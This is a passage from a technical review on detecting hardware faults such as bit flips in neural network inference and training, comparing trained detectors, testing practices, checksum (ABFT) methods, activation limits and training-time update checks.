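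Comparing alarm rates across devices can make even a poor detector useful. If a detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 98%, and a chip starts to corrupt 1% of its outputs, the chip's alarm rate rises from 5% to 5.93%. Over 10,000 outputs, the expected number of alarms rises from 500 to 593. If alarms are independent, the count has a standard deviation of only about 22, so the increase is clear even though most of the alarms are false. The comparison works best if the operator distributes inputs among the chips at random. Otherwise, a chip that happens to get harder inputs will look defective.

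### When a second run comes too late

A rerun can correct an answer only if nobody has acted on it yet. The simplest protection is to hold each answer until the detector has checked it. This adds almost no delay for an image classifier, because its detector is fast. Napolean and colleagues block the next layer of the network until their check has passed. They also mention letting the computation continue and undoing it if the check fails, but that works only if every later step can be undone.

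If a vehicle has to brake before a second run could finish, the system needs a safe default, such as slowing down. A false alarm then causes an unnecessary slowdown instead of a rerun, so the threshold should be higher than when an alarm only triggers a rerun. Elkan points out that the consequences of a decision can differ from case to case, as they do for card payments of different sizes. One detector can therefore use several thresholds, with a low one for answers that the system still has time to rerun and a higher one for those that would trigger the safe default.

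Acting on an alarm is difficult for generated text because users often see each word as soon as the model produces it. Napolean and colleagues flipped single bits in the 32-bit sums inside a medical language model that was answering multiple-choice questions. Flips in the top eight bits turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 5.8% of trials but changed the text in 84.9%. The model gave the answer letter early, before the error had built up. An alarm at the end of the response would come after the user had read the corrupted explanation.

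A service can hold back a short stretch of text until the detector has checked it. At that model's unprotected speed of 11.4 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer would delay the text by just under two seconds. After an alarm, the system should also discard the key-value cache entries from the suspect stretch, because it would otherwise use corrupted values to compute later tokens. If the fault began before the buffered text, the system has to start again from the prompt and tell the user that the earlier text may be wrong.

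## Testing whether the detector will hold up in use

Thresholds and waiting rules depend on accurate estimates of the detection rate and false alarm rate. Builders measure both rates on faults they created and inputs they chose, and several common shortcuts make a detector look better than it is.

### The same fault in training and test data

CLED's 11,490 corrupted summaries came from only 100 faults. If Zhu and colleagues split the summaries at random, a typical fault supplied about 92 for training and 23 for testing. In that case, the 89% detection rate applies to new articles summarized by a model with a fault the detector was trained on, but in use nearly every fault will be new to the detector.

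The result also looks more precise than it is because many summaries share a fault. The test set held about 2,300 corrupted summaries. If each were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. At the other extreme, if the forest catches either all or none of a fault's summaries, there are only 100 independent results, one per fault, and the margin is about 6 points.

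Assigning each fault, with all its outputs, to either training or testing removes the overlap. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, split the data in a similar way for a detector of wrong solutions to math problems, keeping all attempts at a question on the same side. Hegde added this safeguard after finding overlap in an earlier version. The detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.781 in these grouped tests and 0.741 on the final test questions, so even a careful split can give slightly optimistic results.

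Inputs can leak from training data into test data in the same way. For MobileNetV3, Cano-Páez and colleagues had 17,200 examples per class but only about 5,800 suitable pictures, so the average picture appears about three times. A random split puts most of the test pictures in the training data too. To test on new faults and new pictures together, a builder could set aside 20% of each, test only on those faults with those pictures, and train on the remaining faults with the remaining pictures. The builder never needs to run training faults with test pictures, or test faults with training pictures, so this split wastes no computing time.

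A new fault may behave much like an old one if it strikes the same layer or bit position. In the encoder of OPUS-MT, the translation model that Zhu and colleagues tested, a flip in the top exponent bit can make a layer pass on only its constant bias values. The corrupted translation then depends on the layer and not on the input. For example, a fault in the first layer produced "All-for- and-for-for-", while one in the fifth produced mostly dashes. If a forest is trained on faults from every layer, its training data includes all of these texts. Keeping one layer entirely for testing shows whether the forest can recognize a text it was not trained on.

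The test should also hold out bit positions. For T5, training on flips in the top four exponent bits and testing on flips in the fifth, which mostly cause grammar errors, would show how well the detector detects damage milder than most of its training data. If performance drops sharply from the random split to these stricter ones, the detector relied on faults resembling those in its training data.

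### When accuracy says little

Gao and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.6% for their CLIP detector on the FlightLLM accelerator. Their data contained 356,000 faulty outputs and 10,000 clean ones, so a rule that always answers "faulty" would score

356,000 / 366,000 = 97.3%

without reading a single signal. The detector is far more useful than the gap of 1.3 points suggests, because it accepts 88.5% of the clean outputs and the rule accepts none. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faulty and clean outputs that a detector gets right, makes the difference visible. It is 93.7% for the detector and 50% for the rule.

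In use, where nearly all outputs are clean, the same detector would be right only about 88.5% of the time, much less often than a rule that never raises an alarm.

Other simple rules can do surprisingly well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether a language model's program will pass its tests. The classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. The study therefore also tested the classifier after removing the part of each hidden value that prompt length could explain. The natural baselines for a fault detector are the largest softmax value, the length of the answer and a filter for NaN and infinite values. The builder should run all of them on the same test data as the detector.

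### Faults that are easy to see

Testers often inject faults into the bits where they expect damage. Gao and colleagues chose the highest bits of FlightLLM's partial results, and Geissler and colleagues chose the top exponent bits. Targeting these bits saves time, but the resulting detection rate is an average over only the bits the testers chose.

To convert such results into a rate for random flips, let *h* be the share of flips in one bit position that do harm, and *D* the share of those harmful flips that the detector catches. If every position is equally likely to flip, the overall detection rate is

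Σ(h·D) / Σh,

where both sums run over all bit positions.

Suppose that half of the flips in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight are harmful, and the detector catches 99% of those harmful flips. In each of the other 15 positions, 0.2% of flips are harmful, and the detector catches 70% of those. If flips are equally likely in every position, it catches (0.495 + 0.021) / 0.53 = 97.4% of harmful flips overall. But if a defective arithmetic unit caused harmful errors of which half resembled top-bit flips and half resembled flips in the other positions, the same detector would catch only 84.5% of them.

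Both figures are correct, but each applies to one mixture of faults. If a builder publishes the detection rate for every bit position, others can work out the rate for their own hardware. Measuring these rates requires enough harmful faults in every position, including those where it takes hundreds of flips to find one.

### Simulated faults and real chips

The published results for CCED, CLED, ESupNNet and the FlightLLM detectors all come from faults simulated in software. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to corrupt the FPGA itself, but the framework that runs FlightLLM doesn't let user programs access the port this requires.

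Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, compared simulated faults with faults on a real chip. They ran 14 image classifiers on AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), a ready-made accelerator design for FPGAs. For each classifier, they flipped 5,000 bits of the chip's configuration memory, one at a time, and classified 500 pictures after each flip. They then repeated the test in software, first with flips in 32-bit weights and then with one bit of an activation stuck at 1.

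| Effect on the 500 answers | Real chip | Simulated weight faults | Simulated activation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 86.1% | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| Only the confidence scores change | 0.3% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| Up to 10% of answers change | 5.9% | 24.5% | 12.7% |
| More than 10% of answers change | 6.6% | 25.2% | 6.5% |
| The chip hangs or crashes | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues' conclusion that software tests underestimate the impact of faults holds only for faults that have some effect. Of those, 90% changed at least one answer on the chip, compared with 50% of the simulated weight faults and 25% of the simulated activation faults. But a random bit flip was much less likely to have any effect on the chip, because many configuration bits control nothing that the design uses. When all flips are counted, simulated weight faults changed answers four times as often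 as real configuration faults.

The comparison has other limits. The DPU computes with 8-bit integers and the simulation used 32-bit floating-point numbers, so they differed in number format as well as method. The simulated weight flips also did surprisingly high damage. In T5 and Stable Diffusion, a single exponent bit accounted for nearly all the harm, but in this simulation a quarter of random flips changed more than 10% of the answers.

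Buccellato and colleagues' fault-injection method could be used to test a detector, though they did not test one themselves. Each injection took about 10.5 seconds on the chip, mostly to reload the configuration, compared with 2.8 seconds in software. At 10.5 seconds each, 5,000 injections would take about 15 hours on one board, and saving the softmax values from each run would provide test data for a detector. Their results also suggest which faults to hold out of training. Faults in the chip's wiring were mostly severe, while faults in its lookup tables, which carry out the logic, mostly changed a few answers. A detector trained only on wiring faults could miss many of the milder ones.

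A radiation test comes even closer to real conditions, because particles can strike weights, activations and control circuits. Memon and colleagues' proton beam produced lasting silent errors of the kind a detector should catch, but they saved only the winning class. A team could record every check signal under the beam, then rerun the same inputs on an undamaged chip to identify which outputs were corrupted. It could later use that data to test many detectors.

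### False alarms from ordinary mistakes

A healthy model might give two classes a softmax value of 0.5 each when an input is ambiguous between them. A fault that shifts a confident output halfway toward another class produces the same two values. The detector can distinguish these cases only if the fault also changes the remaining scores or some other signal.

Training data can make this problem worse. Cano-Páez and colleagues left out pictures that the main model gets wrong without a fault, so their detector had no examples from which to learn the difference between a fault and an ordinary mistake. The test data also left out these pictures, so the published false alarm rates do not show the consequences.

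Their fault-free results on ordinary test pictures allow a rough estimate for ResNet-50. Let *a* be the main model's accuracy, *F* the false alarm rate on correct answers and *M* the share of ordinary mistakes that the detector flags. If the combined accuracy *A* is the share of outputs that the detector judges correctly, then

A = a·(1 − F) + (1 − a)·M.

With a = 80.9%, F = 3.8% and A = 81.6%, *M* is about 20%. The detector would flag about 7% of all fault-free outputs, almost twice the published rate of 3.8%. The estimate is sensitive to *F*, and the published rate covers masked faults as well as clean runs. If *F* were 2% on clean runs alone, *M* would be about 12%, and the detector would flag about 4% of all fault-free outputs. In both cases, it would flag ordinary mistakes several times as often as correct answers.

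An alarm on an ordinary mistake, which the main model makes without any corruption, may be useful if a person reviews the answer. If the alarm triggers a second run instead, that run is wasted because it produces the same wrong answer. Including ordinary mistakes in the training data as uncorrupted examples, as Reviriego and colleagues did, teaches the detector to accept more of them. The builder should also report separate false alarm rates for the main model's right and wrong answers, since the proportion of each will change with the inputs.

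Unfamiliar inputs can raise the false alarm rate even further. With TERMon, an operator who planned to repeat 1% of runs would repeat 13.6% on fault-free hardware if the inputs changed to house numbers.

### How similar classifiers cope with new data

The best evidence on transfer comes from probes, which are classifiers that use a language model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is wrong. Most are logistic regressions. Probes detect ordinary mistakes instead of hardware faults, but researchers train both kinds of detector on labeled examples of good and bad outputs.

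Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, ran the most careful of these tests. Two language models wrote programs and then judged, yes or no, whether each was correct. The probe had to predict whether each judgment was right. Campos and colleagues trained it on programming-contest problems and tested it on practical tasks that use software libraries. In a second test, they trained it on programs in one programming language and tested it on solutions to new problems in another.

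The table gives the area under the ROC curve. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its own yes-or-no answer. The six-direction probe uses only the part of the hidden state that controls the answer. Campos and colleagues located that part by copying pieces of the hidden state from one input to another and checking whether the answer changed too.

| Model and predictor | Contest problems | Library tasks | Same programming language | New programming language |
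|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ordinary probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, six-direction probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ordinary probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss-20b, six-direction probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

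The ordinary probe lost about 0.1 when the programming language changed and fell to chance on the library tasks. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe that did best on familiar problems did worst on the new ones. Confidence was a weak predictor, but changing the programming language hardly affected it, perhaps because it uses no training examples and so cannot overfit.

Choosing the right part of the hidden state helped Qwen3-Coder's probe handle new programming languages. Probes that read six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the benefit didn't come from using fewer signals. The method had no clear advantage for gpt-oss-20b, and it didn't help either model's probe transfer reliably between the two sets of tasks.

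#### Recognizing hard inputs instead of bad outputs

Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better. One trained on contest problems scored 0.656 on library tasks, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on library tasks. But much of this success came from recognizing hard problems. In tests that changed the programming language, scores fell from 0.67–0.81 to 0.58–0.64 when Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem.

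Fault injection can also make a detector look better than it is. A fault changes the network's answer more easily when the top two answers have nearly equal scores, which happens more often on hard inputs. If the builder saves only the faults that change an answer, the faulty examples will contain too many hard inputs, and a detector can beat chance just by recognizing hard inputs.

A detector may recognize difficult inputs instead of corrupted outputs. To test for this, the builder can pair each corrupted output with the clean output for the same input and measure how often the corrupted one gets the higher score. A detector that recognizes only difficult inputs would get 50%.

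#### Other results on transfer

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five language models on six subjects, including law, finance and science. Their classifiers scored 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Part of this drop may come from the method, because training selected a small set of neurons from hundreds of thousands using at most 1,000 questions, and retraining often selected quite different ones. A fault detector that reads ten softmax values is much less able to fit accidental patterns.

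More training data of the same kind may not help a detector work on new kinds of questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. The probe worked on questions about cities, famous people and Olympic medals, but stayed near chance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training on about 2,600 trivia questions gave the same results as training on 48,500, and adding more trivia never improved the predictions for math.

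More varied training data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for false statements scored above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood they were trained on. One scored about 0.28 on other kinds, so it tended to rank true and false statements backward. A probe trained on all kinds together did well on every one. This is a reason to train a fault detector on several types of input and several types of fault rather than collect more examples of one.

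A detector can rank outputs well on new data and still have the wrong threshold. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect claims a source text doesn't support. On a new question-answering dataset, their area under the curve was between 0.837 and 0.943, but the default threshold fitted the new data worse than it fitted the original data. The area under the curve doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

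These results do not show that fault detectors will fail as badly. A flipped exponent bit can change a signal by a factor of billions, which stands out on any dataset, while a wrong fact may barely change the hidden state. When the inputs change, a detector is most likely to miss mild faults.

### A test plan

Before training, the builder should set aside faults covering at least one whole layer, one bit position and one other fault type, along with inputs from a source outside the training data. Nobody should look at the results on this data until the signals, classifier and threshold are final. Campos and colleagues followed this rule when they used only familiar data to choose which layer to read.

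Three tests cover new faults on familiar inputs, familiar faults on new inputs, and new faults on new inputs. If the detector does poorly only on the third, it can handle either change alone but not both together. Each test should use the threshold from the original data, because an operator won't have labeled faults to adjust it with later.

#### How many faults are enough

Suppose the detector catches all 300 held-out faults. If its true miss rate is *q*, the probability of this happening is (1 − q)^300. Setting that probability to 5% gives

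q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

If the detector catches all 300 harmful faults in a test, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such faults. Dividing 3 by the number of faults gives almost the same limit. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faults without a miss. If one bit flip in 80 is harmful and each run takes a tenth of a second, collecting those faults takes roughly seven hours.

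The 300 results must come from 300 different faults. If they instead come from 30 faults, with ten outputs each, and the detector catches either all or none of a fault's outputs, the limit rises to 9.5%.

When the detector has missed some cases, the builder can calculate the interval by resampling whole faults. A program draws as many faults as the test contains, allowing repeats, and computes the detection rate from all their outputs. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Campos and colleagues resampled whole programming problems in the same way.

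A confidence interval does not cover faults that the test left out. Cano-Páez and colleagues report error margins between 0.14% and 1.99% for their fault injection, at 99% confidence. These margins show that they simulated enough flips to represent all the flips they could have simulated, but do not account for defects in real arithmetic units.

#### When the main model changes

A new version of the main model can make an old detector useless. In a small test in *CHORD* (2026), detectors of false answers trained on one language model did little better than chance on two others, even though all three models had hidden states of the same length. An update usually changes a model less than switching to a different one does, but further training can still matter. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred worse between some kinds of falsehood in chat models than in the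 base models they were made from. According to *Grounding Probes*, each of its probes works for only one model, one layer and one numeric precision, so even a quantized copy needs a new test.

The builder can start by running 10,000 clean pictures through the quantized network to see whether the false alarm rate has changed. This takes about 17 minutes at a tenth of a second per picture. If the rate has changed, a new threshold can correct it. The builder then has to repeat the fault injection, because quantization also changes which faults do harm. If the detector learned to look for enormous values that the new number format can't produce, changing the threshold won't fix it.

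#### When to retrain

Any of the following should lead the operator to test the detector again, and to retrain it if the results have worsened:

- Someone changes the main model's weights, its number format or the software that runs it.
- The alarm rate leaves its normal range. Repeating the flagged runs on another chip helps to show whether the inputs have changed or the first chip is failing.
- The detector catches fewer faults in a regular test. An operator can inject a few hundred new faults into a spare copy of the model every month and compare the detection rate with the original interval.
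- Engineers confirm a hardware fault that the detector missed. One such miss says little about the overall rate, but it may reveal a type of fault that the training data left out.

After retraining, the builder needs a new set of test faults, because the old set has already influenced the decision to retrain.

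## When an exact check or a simple limit serves better

Some checks test a fixed rule, such as whether a sum comes out the same when computed in two ways, while a trained detector estimates whether signals look unusual. These checks need no examples of faults and can be more reliable than a trained detector, but each covers only part of the system.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory adds spare bits to the data, chosen so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. With seven bits, the groups could be positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If bit 6 flips, the second and third groups contain an odd number of 1s. The first positions in those two groups, 2 and 4, add up to 6, so the memory flips bit 6 back. One more spare bit, covering all the others, lets the memory detect two flips but not repair them. A common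 design uses eight spare bits for every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more storage.

Error-correcting memory repairs single-bit flips in stored weights, the faults on which Reviriego's and Cano-Páez's teams trained their detectors. On a machine where this memory is working, such a detector is worth adding only if it also catches other kinds of fault.

Besides arithmetic errors, error-correcting memory does not protect against errors on unprotected communication paths or three or more flips in the same piece of data, as Altenbernd and colleagues point out. Multiple flips matter most under radiation. Ma and Bloom simulated particle strikes on 8-bit regression networks, with a third of the strikes flipping several neighboring bits. With error-correcting codes, the networks tolerated 1.62 times as many flipped bits before their error rose by 5%, but only 1.07 times as many before it rose by 50%.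 Small satellites built from ordinary commercial parts typically have no error-correcting memory.

### A checksum test on a small matrix product

Checksum tests, also called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), cover arithmetic. They compute the row sums of a matrix product in two ways. Take this product:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = A × B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                | 43  50 |
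```

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The rows of C must add up to 41 and 93, and they do.

Suppose a fault flips one bit in the last entry of C and changes 50 to 58. The second row then adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the test fails.

A second set of sums can locate the error, as Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) explain in *V-ABFT*. These weighted sums count the first column once and the second column twice. The second row should give 143, but it gives 43 + 2 × 58 = 159. The weighted sum is too high by 16 and the plain sum by 8. Since 16 / 8 = 2, the error is in column 2, and subtracting 8 restores the correct value of 50. The method assumes at most one error per row. For example, errors of +8 and −8 in the same row would cancel in the plain sum.

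The test takes little arithmetic. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the product needs about 69 billion multiplications and the plain row test about 17 million. But the test also has to read the matrices from memory, which adds time, and Huang and colleagues point out that memory access already limits the speed of language models. They propose testing only the layers that keep or reduce the width of the internal representation, since layers that widen it damp errors.

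### Why a corrupted weight can pass

A checksum test verifies the multiplication but not the numbers that go into it. Suppose B holds the weights, and a bit flip turns its 8 into 0 before the test begins. The rows of B now add up to 11 and 7, so the test computes expected row sums of 25 and 61. The rows of the product are (19, 6) and (43, 18), which also add up to 25 and 61, so the test passes even though one of the weights is wrong.

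One remedy is to compute the row sums of B once, from clean weights, and store them. The test would then still compare against 41 and 93, and the mismatch would reveal the fault. But a fault can also corrupt the stored sums, so they need protection too.

### The tolerance for rounding

With integers, the two sums match exactly unless something went wrong. With floating-point numbers, rounding happens at different points in the two calculations, so the test needs a tolerance. A tolerance that is too small causes false alarms on working hardware, while one that is too large misses real errors.

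Khosla (2026) explains in *Calibrating the Checksum* why the classical formula for the tolerance fails in modern networks. The formula is valid only if the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is at most 0.01. For 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16.

Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 products and set the tolerance to give an estimated one false alarm per million products. The test caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips (76%), short of the 90% target fixed in advance, and none of 600 corruptions in the lowest fraction bits. The missed exponent flips are more worrying than the missed fraction flips, which matter little.

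Khosla also found an error in the analysis code that had lowered some measured detection rates by up to 14 percentage points. The alarm rule only checked whether the difference exceeded the tolerance, so it could miss invalid results, because comparing NaN with the tolerance returns false. The rule has to raise an alarm for every infinite or NaN difference.

*V-ABFT* calculates a separate tolerance for each row from the mean, smallest and largest values in the matrices. In its tests, this method caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 numbers without a false alarm and slowed matrix products on Ascend AI chips by 12% on average. Khosla's 76% figure also includes flips in the three lowest exponent bits. Checking a result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits allows a tolerance about 1,000 times smaller, but requires changing the multiplication code. *Sketching the Error,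 Not the Product* (2026) describes a test that leaves that code unchanged, locates several wrong entries and, by design, raises no false alarms.

Checksums have done much worse on defective hardware. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues in which 32-bit checksum tests failed to flag corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines from a production cluster. Ma's team thought the errors were small enough to pass as rounding, but Altenbernd and colleagues suspect the faults were outside the matrix multiplication units.

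### Three checks for transformers

Three designs from 2025 adapt checksums to transformers. Their figures are not directly comparable because the designs protect different things and use different measures of success.

#### ReaLM

*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deals with chips that multiply 8-bit integers. Running such a chip at a lower voltage saves energy but causes arithmetic errors. An exact checksum would trigger a recomputation for nearly every error, although most are harmless. ReaLM estimates the size of the errors, counts those large enough to matter and recomputes only when the count passes a limit.

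In a test on one part of the attention calculation in OPT-1.3B, a small language model, errors at low voltage raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The extra circuits increased chip area by 1.42% and power use by 1.79%. ReaLM deliberately lets some errors through, so perplexity is a better measure of its success than the share of errors caught.

The limits come from fault injection on the model, so a new model may need new limits, much as it would need a newly trained detector. ReaLM also assumes that error-correcting memory protects the stored data, and it doesn't cover text generation for one user at a time, which usually runs on separate circuits.

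#### The custom attention checker

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) uses one checksum for a whole attention calculation, including its softmax. Attention produces a weighted average of rows of numbers, and the sum of that average equals the weighted average of the row sums. For example, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the rows (2, 4) and (6, 4) average to (5, 4), which adds up to 9. The rows add up to 6 and 10, and 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10 is also 9.

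The checker detected between 96.9% and 98.9% of single bit flips in simulated circuits for four language models. Another 0.6% to 2.7% of the flips hit the checker itself and caused false alarms. These percentages are shares of injected faults, so they don't measure how often the checker would raise an alarm on a fault-free run. The remaining 0.3% to 0.5% went unnoticed, partly because they produced NaN, which a separate filter could catch. The checker added about 5% to chip area and less than 1.9% to energy use.

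The high detection rate seems inconsistent with the published formulas, which use the same attention weights for both sums. If a fault swaps the two weights in the example, the output becomes (3, 4), which adds up to 7, and the check also gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7, so the wrong output passes. The simulated faults included flips in the query values, from which the chip computes these weights, so the test should have missed many of them. It may have detected them by comparing the checksums with those of a fault-free run, which a deployed chip doesn't have.

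#### FT-Transformer

*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds its checks into attention code that runs on an ordinary GPU. It keeps eight sums for each row of a block instead of one, and each sum adds up every eighth entry. When a row has several errors, they are then less likely to fall into the same sum. When one bit in 10 million was wrong, the eight sums covered 92.5% of errors, compared with 48% for a traditional checksum.

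The same sums also check the exponentials in the softmax, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Dai and colleagues use a range check for the softmax's denominator instead, since its smallest and largest possible values are known. If the denominator falls outside that range, the code replaces it with an approximation.

Protection increased the running time of attention by 13.9% on average. In simulations of four complete models, including GPT-2 and BERT, detection added 4.7%, and correcting an error in every attention calculation added 9.1%. The softmax check caught 97.2% of faults with a false alarm rate of 5.9%, which is no better than many trained detectors. The tolerance for the matrix checksums also had to be between 0.4 and 0.5, because rounding caused false alarms below that range and the test missed some errors above it.

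### Limits on activation values

A simple limit is easier to add than a checksum. The builder runs the main model on ordinary inputs and records the smallest and largest activations in each protected layer. In use, the system either raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range or replaces the value and continues.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested such limits on three image classifiers with 32-bit weights. The limits caught at least 98.9% of the single flips that changed a correct answer, and raised no alarms on the 1,000 fault-free test pictures. With a sample that small, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

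Almost all the harmful weight flips hit the top exponent bit, which explains why simple limits worked so well. A trained detector for floating-point weights should therefore have to beat these limits, not just random guessing. The tests of Dr. DNA showed that the limits do worse on other faults.

Replacing the bad values can make a second run unnecessary, but how well this works depends on what replaces them. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong after ten flips in the sign or exponent bits of weights.

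| Main model | No protection | Reduce to the limit | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |

A damaged weight can push every value in a feature map over the limit. Reducing those values to the limit leaves the whole map at the highest allowed value, while setting them to zero removes the map's contribution.

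Limits can't catch errors that stay within the normal range. Ma and Bloom found that two versions of clipping removed only 1% to 2% of the extra error that bit flips caused in their 8-bit regression networks. In these networks, a flip rarely produces a huge value, and the size of an internal value affects the answer directly.

### Checks during training

A transient fault during normal use damages one answer, but during training it can corrupt the gradient, which determines how the weights change. Every later step then builds on the damaged weights, so a check has to prevent the corrupted update or undo it soon afterward.

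#### Watching the size of updates

Altenbernd and colleagues look for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates. Let *R* be the typical size of an update in the group of weights that changes most, and ΔR its change since the last step. Their detector raises an alarm when

ΔR > μ / (α·√ΔG),

where μ is the average ΔR early in training, ΔG is the rise in the overall size of the gradient, and α sets the sensitivity. They chose α = 0.05. If the gradient grows by 1, an alarm requires a jump of 20 times the early average. If it grows by 100, twice the average is enough.

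After an alarm, the system recomputes the step. The team tested this on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with a fault about once every 100 steps. In the largest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputation brought it back to 3.26. Without protection, each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. The detector added about 1% to the running time and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

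The test favored the method because the team injected the most damaging faults and switched them off during recomputation, whereas a defective chip could repeat the error.

The detector also raises an alarm if the gradient's size is infinite or NaN. Training code usually limits a large gradient by multiplying it by the permitted size divided by the actual size. If the actual size is infinite, this factor is zero, which discards the whole gradient. One faulty chip in a large cluster could therefore waste the work of thousands of others.

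#### TrainSDC

*TrainSDC* combines recomputation with a threshold. Faults in the queries and keys, the values from which attention computes its weights, barely change the loss at first but do the most lasting damage. The system therefore computes queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much each monitored layer enlarges its input and compares this with the same measurement on the other GPUs working on that step. If there is an alarm, the system repeats the step before updating the model's weights.

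These checks caught 71% of injected faults in Llama 3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B. Across both models, they raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, or 0.06%. They added 1.65% to Llama's running time and 6.76% to Qwen's.

A third measure makes faults less harmful instead of detecting them. The system multiplies the loss by 2^15 before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by 2^15 afterward. While the gradients are scaled up, more of their exponent bits are 1, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

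The *TrainSDC* experiments also directly compare a learned detector (LLMFT) with simpler checks, which is rare. The table shows how much the faults raised Llama's final perplexity, grouped by how many numbers each fault corrupted.

| Protection | Added running time | 10 numbers | 100,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training failed |
| Filter for NaN and infinity | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.60 |
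| Attention checksums (ATTNChecker) | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.40 |
| Learned detector (LLMFT) | 13.50% | 3.86 | 22.20 |
| Update check of Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.10% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The learned detector did poorly, but it was at a disadvantage because the team had not retrained it for these models. The update check also added far more overhead here than the 1% that Altenbernd and colleagues measured.

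Detection explains only part of TrainSDC's success. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, scaling the gradients alone reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07. Recomputation alone reduced it only to 4.00, and the threshold check alone to 3.37. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, none of the three was sufficient alone.

### Choosing and combining checks

| Check | What it catches | False alarms | Running cost | What has to change | Can it correct? |
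|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flips in a stored word | Almost none | About 12.5% more storage | The memory hardware | Yes, one flip per word |
| Checksum test | Arithmetic errors above the tolerance | None with integers; otherwise depends on the tolerance | About 5% to 14% more time in GPU and AI-chip tests | The matrix code or the chip | Yes, usually one error per sum |
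| Activation limits | Values outside the normal range | Few on familiar inputs | A comparison for every protected value | Extra steps between layers | Partly, by replacing values |
| Trained detector | Faults that disturb the check signals | Often 2% to 12% | Under 0.1% more time for CCED, plus reruns | Access to the signals and a set of faulty examples | No, it needs a second run |

The trained detector can cover a whole computation without changes to the main model, which is its main advantage, but its main weakness is the false alarm rate. The best choice between the detector, an exact check and a simple limit depends on how much of the system the operator controls.

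| Situation | Checks to use first | What a trained detector can add |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, used through a paid service | Repeating important requests | A check on the text, which is often the only signal available |
| Programmable chip | Comparison with stored results, and a reload after a mismatch | Coverage between those comparisons |
| Large GPU service | Error-correcting memory, a NaN filter, and checksums in the most sensitive layers | Coverage of other operations, and a comparison of alarm rates between chips |
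| Satellite | Error-correcting memory if available, otherwise checksums on stored weights and regular reloads | Reruns after faults in arithmetic or temporary values |
| Training run | Checks on update size, and recomputation of suspicious steps | Little, on the present evidence |

A detector that reads the final scores can complement checksums because it can respond to weights that were already wrong, to faults in operations without a checksum, and to errors in the chip's control logic. But it may add little if it misses many of the same faults. For example, if checksums catch 90% of harmful faults, the detector catches 95%, and their misses are independent, together they would catch 99.5%. If the detector instead catches every fault that the checksums catch and half of the rest, the combined rate is only 95%. The builder should therefore measure the detector on the faults that the checksums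 miss.

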